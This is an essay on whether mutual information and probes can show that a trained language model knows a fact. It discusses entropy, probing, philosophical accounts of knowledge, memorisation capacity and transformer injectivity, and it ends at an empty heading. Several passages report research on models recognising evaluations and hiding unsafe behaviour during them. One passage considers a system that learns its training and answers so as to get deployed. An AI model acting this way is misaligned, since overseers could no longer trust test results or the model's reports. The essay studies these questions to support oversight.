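# Can information-theoretic measures show that a trained model knows something?

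## What is claimed when a model is said to know something, and what mutual information measures

Information theory measures how much learning one quantity reduces an observer's uncertainty about another. Researchers who study neural networks use its measures to put a number on the otherwise loose claim that a trained model knows a fact. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, consists of millions or billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the network predicts text well. When a user types a prompt, the network computes a series of long vectors, layer by layer, and then predicts the next piece of text. The vector at a given layer and position is called a representation, and its entries are called activations. People don't write facts into the weights by hand and can't look them up there as they could in a database, so anyone who says that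 the model knows something needs evidence and an account of what that evidence has to show.

What it means to say that a model knows something matters most when someone intends to act on the claim. Here, a knowledge claim is a statement that a trained model knows a particular fact or property, made to support a decision about the model. The overseer is the person or automated system that makes the decision and must judge the model's conduct from what is observable.

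One example is the claim that a model knows when someone is testing it. Developers run safety tests before release and use the results to predict how the model will behave in ordinary use. Those predictions are unreliable if the model recognises tests and behaves better during them. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work, including findings that models tend to conceal unsafe behaviour under evaluation. Whether a clean test result justifies release therefore depends on whether the claim is true. Some of the evidence comes from models' internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that activations separate test prompts from ordinary ones in six models whose outputs rarely mention a test.

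A second claim is that a model knows when the code it wrote is flawed. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) contrasts the representations of correct and incorrect programs for the same task, then uses the difference to pick better programs without running tests. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) reports that other researchers look for the signal before the model generates anything, to predict failure. In everyday use, the signal would help decide which programs to keep and which to send to a human reviewer. A more serious decision is how to respond when a model hands over a broken program, since an overseer would want to treat a model that knew the program was broken differently from one that couldn't tell.

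The third claim is that the model no longer knows certain facts. Developers use "unlearning" methods to remove knowledge that would help with, say, cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Whether they can safely give outsiders access to the model depends on whether that knowledge is gone or only harder to reach. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising the right keywords in a prompt recovers much of the unlearned knowledge. This claim is harder to support than the other two because a single successful extraction refutes it, and even many failed attempts don't quite prove it.

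### Information in the weights and in the activations

These claims concern either a model's weights or its activations. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) describes the weights as a representation of past data and the activations as a representation of data the network has not seen before. A claim that a model knows this prompt is a test, or that this program has a bug, is about the activations it computes from that one input. Whether it still knows a fact after unlearning depends on what training left in the weights.

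The distinction also has a mathematical side. Information theory deals with random variables, quantities that could have taken other values, so we have to say which quantities vary. This is simple for activations. We can hold the weights fixed and draw prompts at random from a collection in which half are tests and half are ordinary requests. The property (test or not) and the representation then both vary from prompt to prompt. We do have to ask about a specific property, because the measure can break down if we ask how much the activations reveal about the whole input. A trained network is a deterministic map, and Achille and colleagues point out that its output therefore has infinite mutual information with the input.

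Mutual information is harder to apply to weights, because a finished model has only one set of them and the fact in question is also fixed. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, for example, and sampling more prompts does not make that year vary. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) address this by imagining that the answer could have been 1949, in which case the training data and the weights would have been different too. Write Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training, U for the unlearning procedure and I for mutual information. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if and only if I(U(θ); Y) = 0, which means that the resulting weights would not be predictably different if the answer had been different. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge, such as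 whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

This definition of removal is clean, but nobody can compute it from the one model they have. As a substitute, Deeb and Roger retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test whether other removed facts, independent of the first, also return. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, faced the same problem for whole datasets. They start with the mutual information between the training data and the trained model, but set it aside because an entropy can't be estimated from a single sample. Instead they measure how much shorter a text's compressed form becomes when the model is used to help compress it. On random strings, which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorised, GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure is a capacity, so it doesn't show whether a model has stored any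 particular fact.

### Entropy and mutual information

The definitions go back to the engineer Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, published in 1948. The entropy of a variable T measures uncertainty about its value:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where the sum runs over the possible values t and p(t) is the probability of each. A fair yes/no property has an entropy of 1 bit. If "yes" has probability 0.9 the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, since a guesser would usually be right anyway, and if the answer is certain the entropy is zero.

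The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, once somebody has learned R. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between T and R is zero exactly when they are independent, and it does not limit how much computation might be needed to predict T from R.

Suppose half the prompts in a collection are tests, and a reader of the model's activations gives a yes/no verdict on whether each prompt is a test. The verdict is correct 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Before the verdict, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a prompt is a test. Afterwards, the uncertainty is H(0.1), the entropy of a yes/no variable with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, which is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. The verdict therefore gives 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits,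 of information.

An accuracy of 90% can correspond to only half a bit of information because the recipient does not know which answers are wrong. Shannon gave the example of a channel that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. For the same reason, it transmits 919 bits a second, not 990. A channel that outputs pure noise still gets half the digits right, so counting correct digits would give 500 bits a second, even though the output tells the recipient nothing about the input. Accuracy can also mislead when base rates are uneven. If 90% of the prompts were tests, a reader who always answered "test" would score 90% and convey no information.

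Mutual information is an average over a collection of inputs that the researcher chose. An overseer usually wants to know whether the model recognised a particular test, and a figure of 0.53 bits does not establish that for any single prompt.

Often the more useful quantity is conditional mutual information, the uncertainty about T that R removes for somebody who already knows a third variable C:

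I(T; R | C) = H(T | C) − H(T | R, C)

Test prompts might be longer than ordinary ones. Let C be prompt length. If I(T; R | C) is zero, the activations carry no information about testing beyond what prompt length already provides. Morris and colleagues also use conditioning to separate memorisation from general skill. They condition on the process that generates the data, so if a model can do arithmetic, producing the value of 2¹⁰⁰ does not count as memorisation.

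One theorem about these quantities does a great deal of work in arguments over what models know. The data processing inequality holds that for any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

Processing R can discard or rearrange its information about T but cannot add to it, so c(R) carries no more information about T than R does. In the worked example, the reader computes its verdict from the representation, so 0.53 bits in the verdict guarantee at least 0.53 bits in the representation. The network computes the representation from the prompt, so the activations cannot carry more information about whether a prompt is a test than the prompt's text does. This makes it hard to treat the information in the activations as evidence that the model worked something out.

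### What a probe establishes

The reader in that example is called a probe, which is a predictor that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a model's representations. The probe is not part of the model, and the model never uses its output.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses a simple kind of probe. The training examples include pairs of short texts that differ only in whether the assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it is being evaluated. The researchers subtracted the average activations over deployment contexts from the average over testing contexts, which gave a direction in activation space. The further a new prompt's activations lie along this direction, the higher the prompt scores as test-like. The researchers built a probe for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, 480 in all, and kept the best for each dataset.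 They also compared these probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. These comparisons are a practical way to address the worry about C above.

To get from a probe to mutual information takes one more step, because nobody knows the true probabilities that H(T | R) requires. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out the standard solution. Let the probe give a probability q(t | r) for each possible answer t, given a representation r. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over the correct answers, a penalty which grows as the probe gives the truth less weight. This penalty equals the true conditional entropy plus a term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) for how far the probe's probabilities lie from the real ones. That term is never negative, so the penalty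 can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, and

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

If the probe with 90% accuracy assigns probability 0.9 to each of its verdicts, its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits and the lower bound on mutual information is 0.53 bits. If it assigns probability 0.99 to the same verdicts, the cross-entropy rises to about 0.68 bits and the bound drops to 0.32. The representation and the verdicts are unchanged, so the bound is looser only because the probe is overconfident.

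With real data the bound can be quite informative. Pimentel and colleagues probed BERT, an earlier language model, for the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For English, the entropy of the labels was 3.61 bits and the probe's cross-entropy was 0.23 bits, so BERT's representations carry at least about 3.4 bits of information about part of speech, subject to the error of estimating from a finite sample. They also probed word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. The cross-entropy there was only 0.39 bits, so the context in BERT's representations added an estimated 0.16 bits. For Basque, the estimated gain was slightly negative. The true gain cannot be negative, by the data processing inequality, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to probes that were suboptimal because their training data was finite. The estimated gain is the difference between two lower bounds,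 so it is not itself a lower bound on the true gain.

A probe that succeeds on fresh examples shows that the information is there, but a failed probe doesn't show that it is absent, because the probe may be too weak or applied in the wrong place. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, a well-known unlearning method that perturbs the model's activations on harmful prompts. Probes trained on the treated model do badly, yet people can still extract the information with adversarial prompts, which shows that it was still in the weights.

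### The question that bits leave open

Shannon wrote that messages often have meaning, but that "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", since a telephone line has to carry whatever anyone says into it. In his introduction to the book version (*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*), Weaver adds that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent as regards information. Ignoring meaning is a strength in a theory of telephone lines, but it is a difficulty for someone using it to decide whether to switch off a model because of what the model knows.

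In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint asks what it means, at the level of physics, to say that knowledge is accumulating in a region of a closed physical system, and how someone could test that claim. The opening post of the series, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, gives three versions of the question, in which the system is a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside, a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules), or a list of numbers that changes from one step to the next. Flint wants a definition that does not assume in advance where the agents or computers are, and that covers anything capable of steering the future towards a goal.

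Flint wants a definition of knowledge for practical reasons. A robot vacuum cleaner might build up a detailed understanding of the people it lives with, without anyone intending it, and its owner would want to find out. Worse, a system might come to understand its own training and give whatever answers get it deployed. Its answers about what it knows couldn't be trusted, so the test has to examine its internals. Flint allows that this may be impossible. One of the four definitions he tries and rejects is mutual information, partly because it would count a rock in orbit as having knowledge.

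Someone with a trained network is better placed than Flint's observer of the container, because they can inspect every weight and activation and rerun the network on as many prompts as they like. They still have to decide what to look for, and researchers have given at least six answers. The first and most permissive is that a representation amounts to knowledge of a property if it shares any bits with that property. The second counts only the bits that a decoder of limited power, such as a linear classifier, can extract. The third requires that the model itself use the information, which researchers test by altering the representation and watching the output. The fourth treats information as knowledge only in relation to a goal it helps to achieve. The fifth requires the right content, so a state that tracks exam-style formatting is arguably not knowledge of being tested, however closely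 the two are correlated. The sixth, which an overseer with a decision to make may reasonably adopt, counts only knowledge that somebody can get out of the model.

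## The view that carrying the information is enough

On the most permissive view, a representation counts as knowledge of a property if the two share any information. The philosopher Fred Dretske laid much of the groundwork for this view in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), which starts from Shannon's theory and develops an account of knowledge and belief. In his account, information exists in the world before any mind interprets it. Fingerprints on a gun carry information about who held it, even if no detective ever looks, because the prints depend in a lawful way on the hand. But if two telephones always ring together by coincidence, the ringing of one carries no information about the other.

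Shannon's quantities are averages over everything a source might send. In his own summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), Dretske objects that content has no average: nobody can average the news that a grandmother has had a stroke with the news that a daughter is getting married. He therefore defines information for a single signal. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

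P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1.

Dretske requires a probability of 1 because, with a lower threshold such as 0.9, a signal could carry two pieces of information separately but not together. If a signal made it 0.91 probable that a prompt is a test and 0.91 probable that a contractor wrote it, the probability of both would be only about 0.83 if they were independent. A copy of a copy should also carry what the original carried, but two links at 0.91 can leave the whole chain below 0.9. Dretske also thinks any lower threshold would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, so it is hard to see why a signal that leaves the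 same odds should count as informing anyone.

In *Probability and information*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes called Dretske's requirement of probability 1 a mistake, but did not think it undermined Dretske's general plan. A natural objection is that hardly anything in the world has probability 1, so the requirement would mean that nobody knows much. Dretske replies that we always calculate these probabilities with some conditions held fixed. For example, the spring in a voltmeter could break, but we ignore that possibility when we ask what the pointer indicates. He calls these fixed conditions channel conditions, and admits that choosing them is partly pragmatic.

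A verdict on whether a prompt is a test that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits in Shannon's sense, but it does not carry the information that this prompt is a test by Dretske's definition, which requires a probability of 1. A researcher could reach that probability by narrowing the collection of prompts until every test in it is easy to spot, but this is reasonable only if the model will never meet the prompts left out. An overseer could also act on a probability of 0.9 without claiming that the model knows.

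### Belief as an extra ingredient

Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused or sustained by information, so even a probability of 1 is not enough for knowledge. Suppose you and a friend agree that three quick knocks, a pause, and three more will mean your friend is at the door. If that pattern makes you believe your friend is there, you know it, but if any knock would have convinced you, you don't, even though the knocks carried the same information. Dretske's account therefore requires a believer and a belief caused by the right feature of the signal, and mutual information measures neither of these.

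Forming a belief also involves discarding information. If you glance into a room with 28 people in it, your visual experience contains the information that there are 28, but you don't believe there are 28, because you haven't counted. On Dretske's account, you recognise an apple when you keep the information that it is an apple and discard its exact size, colour and position. A computer that passed on everything it received would be "merely a sophisticated transducer". By this account, a late layer of a neural network that has lost most of the input could be a better candidate for knowledge than an early layer that has kept all of it. Yet the early layer would score at least as high on mutual information, which can't increase from one whole layer to the next. So although the permissive view takes its concept of information from Dretske, he doesn't endorse its conclusion.

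Floridi (2012), in *Semantic information and the network theory of account*, separates holding information from knowing in a different way. He imagines an Oracle who answers yes/no questions by tossing a magic coin that always lands on the right answer, and a Scribe who writes the answers down. Floridi denies that the Scribe knows any of them, even though they are all true and the method never fails, because nothing connects the answers in a way that would let the Scribe explain or infer anything. He argues that information becomes knowledge when it belongs to a network of questions and answers that correctly accounts for it.

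Someone who holds the permissive view can grant all this and ask why an overseer should care. Floridi himself remarks that it hardly matters whether a bus driver knows that the light is red or is merely informed of it, as long as he behaves accordingly. If a model can recite instructions for a cyber-attack, a developer has a problem whether or not the model could explain why they work. This reply is good when the model produces the information, but weaker when the information is only in its activations. The model is then like a messenger carrying an encrypted letter she can't read. Floridi, who also uses the messenger example, thinks it debatable whether she even holds the information in the letter, but beyond debate that she doesn't know it.

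### The argument for the best probe

In language model research, the permissive view usually appears as a claim about method. Pimentel and colleagues argue that if a probe is meant to estimate the mutual information between a property and a representation, researchers should use the best probe they can get. Many researchers had instead preferred simple probes, such as linear classifiers, because they thought a powerful probe might learn the task from its own training labels and so reveal nothing about the model.

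Their argument follows from the bound in the previous section. Of any two probes, the one with the lower cross-entropy on fresh examples gives the tighter bound. Suppose a yes/no property has an entropy of 1 bit, a linear probe leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty and a deep network leaves 0.3. The representation then carries at least 0.7 bits about the property. The linear probe's figure of 0.4 is also a correct lower bound, but it is less useful, and making the probe simpler does not improve it. Pimentel and colleagues applied this argument by training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the one that did best on validation data.

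They also call it a false dichotomy to ask, as other researchers had, whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes the property or that the probe has just learned the task. On a new example, the probe gets information about the answer only from the representation. Whatever the probe learned in training, the data processing inequality means it cannot extract information that the representation lacks. So if a probe has learned to do the task from the representation, the representation contains the information the task requires.

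The argument is valid, but it relies on the premise that mutual information is what we wanted to measure. By the same reasoning, Pimentel and colleagues prove that BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original sentence does, and they end by asking for a rigorous account of how easily information can be extracted.

The advice to use a strong probe is sound for an overseer who wants to show that a model lacks some information, because a strong probe's failure is better evidence of this than a weak probe's. But a strong probe makes it harder to show that the model has worked something out, since the probe may recover the wording of the prompt from the activations and compute the answer itself.

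### Mutual information as a foundation

Flint's series includes a post titled *Knowledge is not just mutual information*. In its main counterexample, a computer in a shipping container scans the room with a camera and records where an object is. The computer's memory then shares information with the object's position. But light from the object also leaves tiny physical traces on the computer's metal case, so the case shares information with the object's position too, and nobody wants to say that the case knows where the object is.

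Several readers defended mutual information in the comments. One accepted that the objects in the counterexamples know something, and added that how much an object knows depends on the level of detail at which we describe it. Another pointed out that the traces in the case exist only at a microscopic scale, so if we measure both objects a little more coarsely, the case's information disappears while the computer's remains. This is an improvement because it distinguishes the case from the computer without mentioning minds or goals, but someone has to choose how coarse the measurement should be.

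The most developed reply is to call mutual information knowledge and then define richer kinds of knowledge on top of it. An object knows about something whenever the two share information. It has know-how if it can take part successfully in a pattern, as a screw does when it fits a threaded hole. Relative to a goal, it learns if experience tends to increase the range of situations in which it achieves the goal, and information is accessible to it if gaining that information helps it pursue the goal. An event near a sleeping person that shifts a few of their cells leaves information in them, but they can't use it for any of their goals. On this proposal, the case and the computer both know where the object is, but they differ in whether the information is accessible to them.

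Flint liked the simplicity but replied that someone would now have to define a goal. He already thought that knowledge had a lot to do with being useful for a goal, so the hard part of his problem remained. He told the reader who accepted the counterexamples that he wanted a notion of knowledge tied to what an AI system could act on. He wouldn't worry much if his robot vacuum cleaner had recorded videos of people, but he might switch it off if it had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, even though the videos might contain all the data needed to build that understanding.

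Part of this disagreement is about the word "know". Both sides accept that the case has the information and that the computer can do something with it. But the disagreement also matters for decisions, because Flint's decision to switch off the robot depends on more than whether the information is present. A definition of knowing that required only the presence of information would put the videos and the understanding in the same category.

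### How many bits a model stores

An advantage of the permissive view is that researchers can measure how much information a model carries. Morris and colleagues, whose estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter came up earlier, trained small GPT-style models from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so a sequence takes 704. If the trained model assigns a sequence probability p, a compression program that uses the model can encode it in −log₂ p bits. If a sequence now needs only 100 bits, the model has stored 604 bits about it.

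The researchers added up these savings over the whole training set, then repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets. The total rose, then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter occupied 16 bits of memory and 3.83 when it occupied 32, so doubling the memory increased capacity by less than a tenth. Training may not find the best possible weights, so these figures are lower bounds on capacity.

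Later experiments show that the number depends on the set-up. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) got 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier result, when they trained all the weights of a small model. With LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, they got between 2 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending on the adapter's size and position in the network. In a similar test with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates only about 0.78 bits per parameter. For made-up facts rather than random strings, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter.

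A model's capacity can rule out sweeping claims about what it has memorised. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text took up around 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of that. Text compresses well, but by far less than a factor of two thousand, so such a model can't have memorised most of its training text.

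Storing information does not require understanding it. Tan and colleagues attached the same kind of adapter to an untrained network with random weights. Once they let the scale of its outputs adjust, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than the 2.96 it stored on a network trained on Wikipedia text.

A model's visible behaviour can also be a poor guide to the information it has stored. In some of the experiments on real text by Morris and colleagues, a simple test on the model's predictions distinguished training passages from new ones very well (a score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5), although the model could not complete any training passage word for word. With very large training sets, models completed some training passages correctly, but no more often than passages they had never seen, so the successes came from general skill at predicting text.

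Another experiment by Tan and colleagues is the best evidence that counting bits can help an overseer. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition, either by showing it the correct answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts when they are right. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained on the answers stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples, a difference that someone checking only accuracy would have missed. When the researchers planted two-digit secrets in the training data of a task, training on answers stored 92% of the secret bits. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely produced a secret by chance and so was never rewarded for one.

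However, all these figures measure something narrower than mutual information. The length −log₂ p comes from the model's own predictions, so it counts only the information that the model uses to predict the text. Information stored in the weights in scrambled form would score zero if it had no effect on the predictions. The best-known numbers for how much a model "knows" therefore already assume a particular decoder, which is unnecessary on the permissive view.

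### Independence of coding, and the meaning of zero

Mutual information does not depend on how a network codes what it carries. If f is any transformation of a representation that can be undone, then

I(T; f(R)) = I(T; R)

because applying f can't add information, and neither can undoing it. A network might mark test prompts by a single direction in activation space, or by an intricate pattern over hundreds of entries, and the measure would be the same. That is valuable when nobody knows what code to look for. Even Flint grants that it could in principle reveal that the computer had found the object to an observer who didn't know how the memory worked, or even that the thing was a computer.

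A value of zero is more conclusive than a positive one, because it shows that R alone can't supply knowledge of T, whatever else knowledge requires. If I(T; R) = 0, no decoder, however powerful, can use R to beat a guess from the base rates. Dretske's condition also fails, since conditioning on r leaves the probability of the property unchanged.

A measurement of zero information can rule out knowledge only if R includes everything the model can draw on when it acts, because some information is present only in a combination of parts. For example, let A be the answer to a yes/no question, let B be the flip of a fair coin, and let C record whether A and B match. Neither B nor C shares any information with A, but anyone who has both can work out A with certainty. A network could spread a property over two positions in a prompt in the same way, and a researcher who examined each position separately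 would measure zero both times.

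## Why mutual information cannot tell a trained model from an untrained one

Two examples persuaded Flint that sharing information is not enough for knowledge, and both have close parallels in neural networks. One is the metal case that carries traces of light from a nearby object. The other is a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. The computer seems to be learning about itself, but the mutual information between any variable X and itself is H(X) − H(X | X) = H(X), because knowing X leaves no uncertainty about X. So the computer's mutual information with itself is already at its maximum before it starts, as is a rock's.

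One reader of Flint's post denied that the case shares much information with the object. The marks on the case depend on the object's position, but also on everything else that affects the photons. An observer who doesn't know about these other influences can't work out the position from the marks. The reader compared this to a one-time pad, a cipher that hides a message with a random key. As with the coin flip at the end of the previous section, someone who has the key can recover the whole message from the ciphertext, but someone without it learns nothing about the message.

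This reply defends mutual information against the metal example, but it makes the answer depend on what the observer already knows. The reader accepted this and added that an observer who knew the other influences precisely enough would be right to treat the marks as knowledge, as we do with photographic film. The reply helps much less with neural networks. A network computes its activations from the prompt by fixed arithmetic, with no unknown influences in between, so a researcher who has the weights has what is needed to decode the activations.

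A reader suggested detecting self-knowledge by looking for a part of the computer that accumulates knowledge about the whole. Flint's post already rules out the simplest version of this. If the whole W includes the part P, then I(P; W) = H(P), whatever P has recorded. Comparing parts that don't overlap does work. The mutual information between the memory that holds the diagram and the wiring of the processor rises as the computer draws, while nothing in the rock changes. But this requires specifying which part is the memory, and Flint wanted a definition that didn't need this.

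He also tried counting only the information in a system's digital states, such as whether each memory cell is high or low. That excludes the case and the rock, but a problem arises when a computer turns its camera recordings into a model of its surroundings. The computer receives no new observations while it does this, so by the data processing inequality its information about the surroundings cannot increase, although most people would say its knowledge does. The same problem arises for a neural network once it has read a prompt.

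### A representation that loses nothing

Pimentel and colleagues proved a general version of this for language models. Let S be a sentence and T any property of interest, and let f be the map from sentences to representations. Suppose f is injective, so that no two sentences share a representation. Then there is a function g that takes each representation back to its sentence, and

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; g(f(S))) = I(T; S)

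Both inequalities follow from the data processing inequality, applied first to f and then to g. The equality holds because g(f(S)) = S. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and the representation has exactly as much information about T as the sentence does.

Suppose four prompts are equally likely and two of them are tests. If a network assigns each prompt a different number, say 0.3, −2, 17 and 41, anyone with the list of assignments can tell from the number which prompt it came from, and so whether it was a test. The mutual information between the number and whether the prompt is a test is therefore 1 bit. Shuffling the numbers among the prompts doesn't change this, so it is also 1 bit for an untrained network that assigns the same four numbers at random, one to each prompt.

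Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT is injective, reasoning informally that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so even vectors drawn at random would never coincide. Under that assumption, a perfect probe would gain I(T; S | W) from using BERT's representations instead of vectors for single words. This is the information that a sentence S adds about a word's grammatical role T once we know the word W. It depends on the language, such as English or Turkish, and would be the same for any injective network.

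### Why the BERT measurements came out differently

The 2020 estimates by Pimentel and colleagues, though now mostly of historical interest, show what probes measure in practice. One task was to label the grammatical relation between two words, which depends heavily on context. For example, "love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". Yet BERT's estimated advantage over fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, was at most 12% of the labels' total entropy. The advantage was largest in English, where the labels had an entropy of 4.48 bits and the remaining uncertainty was 1.00 bits with fastText and 0.45 bits with BERT. In five of the eleven languages, the advantage was under 5%.

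For parts of speech, BERT came out ahead in only five languages, and Basque was not the only one with an impossible negative gain. In Turkish, BERT appeared to have 0.13 bits less information than fastText. Each estimate combines the errors of two probes:

estimated gain = true gain + error of the fastText probe − error of the BERT probe

The error here is the Kullback–Leibler term from the bound on mutual information. The true gain is at least zero, so the Turkish result means that the BERT probe's error exceeded the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits.

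Comparing two baselines shows even more clearly how much the results depend on the probe. Besides fastText, Pimentel and colleagues tried "one-hot" vectors, which just number the words in the vocabulary. As long as every word has its own vector, both kinds identify the word and so carry the same information. But in Tamil, with about 6,300 words of training data, the remaining uncertainty was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with one-hot vectors. This gap of 1.1 bits reflects how easily a probe can learn from each format, and it is ten times the difference between BERT and fastText in the same language.

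### A theorem about decoder-only transformers

Most current chatbots run on decoder-only transformers, networks that read text from left to right and predict the next token. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) replaced the informal argument with a proof that, with probability 1, any two different prompts give these models different representations at the last token. This is true both before training, when the weights are random, and after any finite number of training steps.

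The proof fixes the prompts and lets the weights vary. For two different prompts, h(θ) is the squared distance between their representations when the weights are θ. The network's components are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly near any point, and so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a line in a plane. Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing on a set of measure zero.

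One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first token that differs to the last position. Because the vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make at least one pair collide still form a set of measure zero.

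Training can't push the weights into this set. A step of gradient descent moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. This stretches and bends the space of possible weights, but outside a set of measure zero it can't flatten a region with volume into one without any. So if the probability that the weights produce a collision was zero before the step, it is still zero afterwards.

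The theorem requires smooth activation functions, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and step sizes between 0 and 1. Nikolaou and colleagues found that all 18 well-known models they checked use suitable activation functions. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two words in the vocabulary identical vectors.

They also looked for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, and compared about 5 billion pairs without finding a match. They then took the ten prompts with the closest representations, added every possible next token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

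In an experiment especially relevant to claims about knowledge, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. The next word is "dog" whatever the passage, but the representations at the last token remained clearly distinct. A model can therefore keep information that doesn't affect the next word it produces.

The same problem arises if we use outputs instead of activations, at least when we look at the full list of next-token probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof slightly to show that different prompts almost surely give different lists.

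### Finite precision and rounding

The theorem is about real numbers with unlimited precision, which computers don't have. A representation in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they allow at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different representations. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so once prompts reach roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than representations, and some prompts must share one. But nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, and the argument about mutual information holds as long as no two prompts in the researcher's collection share a representation.

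von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested what happens when activations become less precise. He drew prompts from 100,000 texts and found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at 16 bits, or after rounding each activation to 8 bits. After rounding to 4 bits, which leaves about 16 possible values, he found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

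He also gives a condition that guarantees rounding causes no collisions. Let m be the smallest distance between any two representations, d the number of activations in each, and δ the gap between neighbouring rounded values. Rounding moves each activation by at most δ/2, so the whole vector moves by at most √d · δ/2. Two vectors can't merge if each moves by less than half the distance between them, so there are no collisions if δ < m/√d.

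Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, and a network with rounded weights can still compute finely graded activations. The coarse measurement that Flint's reader proposed would round the activations instead. Coarse enough rounding does destroy some information, but there is no reason to expect the lost information to be what the model doesn't know. A collision between two prompts also loses no information about a property on which they agree.

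The guarantee about training is also an idealisation. Von Strauss points out that it doesn't cover low-precision updates or clipping, which caps the size of updates, and real training runs often use both. But when he trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch, the spacing between representations showed no trend. For the most tightly packed prompts, the distance to the nearest neighbour stayed at about 0.2 times the average vector length, as it had been before training.

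### An untrained network and the truth

Suppose a researcher collects statements like "The World Health Organization was founded in 1948", half of them true, and runs them through a network with random weights. They want to know how much information the network's representations carry about whether each statement is true.

Because there is only one world, the text of an unambiguous statement determines whether it is true. Someone with S and unlimited computation would therefore have no uncertainty about T, so H(T | S) = 0 and I(T; S) = H(T) = 1 bit. The network is injective, so its representations also carry 1 bit about T. This is the maximum, so training cannot increase it.

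The result holds for statements on any subject. Even if they were about digits of π that nobody has computed, the untrained network would still score 1 bit. The decoder that achieves this score recovers the statement from the representation, then looks it up in a complete table of which statements are true. All the knowledge is in the table, but mutual information doesn't depend on where the knowledge comes from.

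The words of a sentence don't always determine whether it is true. For example, "It is raining here" is true on some occasions and false on others, so I(T; S) is less than H(T). Even so, the trained and untrained networks have the same mutual information with T, exactly I(T; S).

The same holds for the claims that overseers care about. If a specification and a program together determine whether the program is correct, a random network given both has full information about every bug. If the wording of a prompt reveals that it is a test, a random network given the prompt has that information too. Researchers also try to predict whether a trained model will write a faulty program before it starts writing. The prompt may not determine this, because the model samples its words, but a random network given the prompt still has as much information about the outcome as the trained model's own activations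 do.

### The cost of getting the information out

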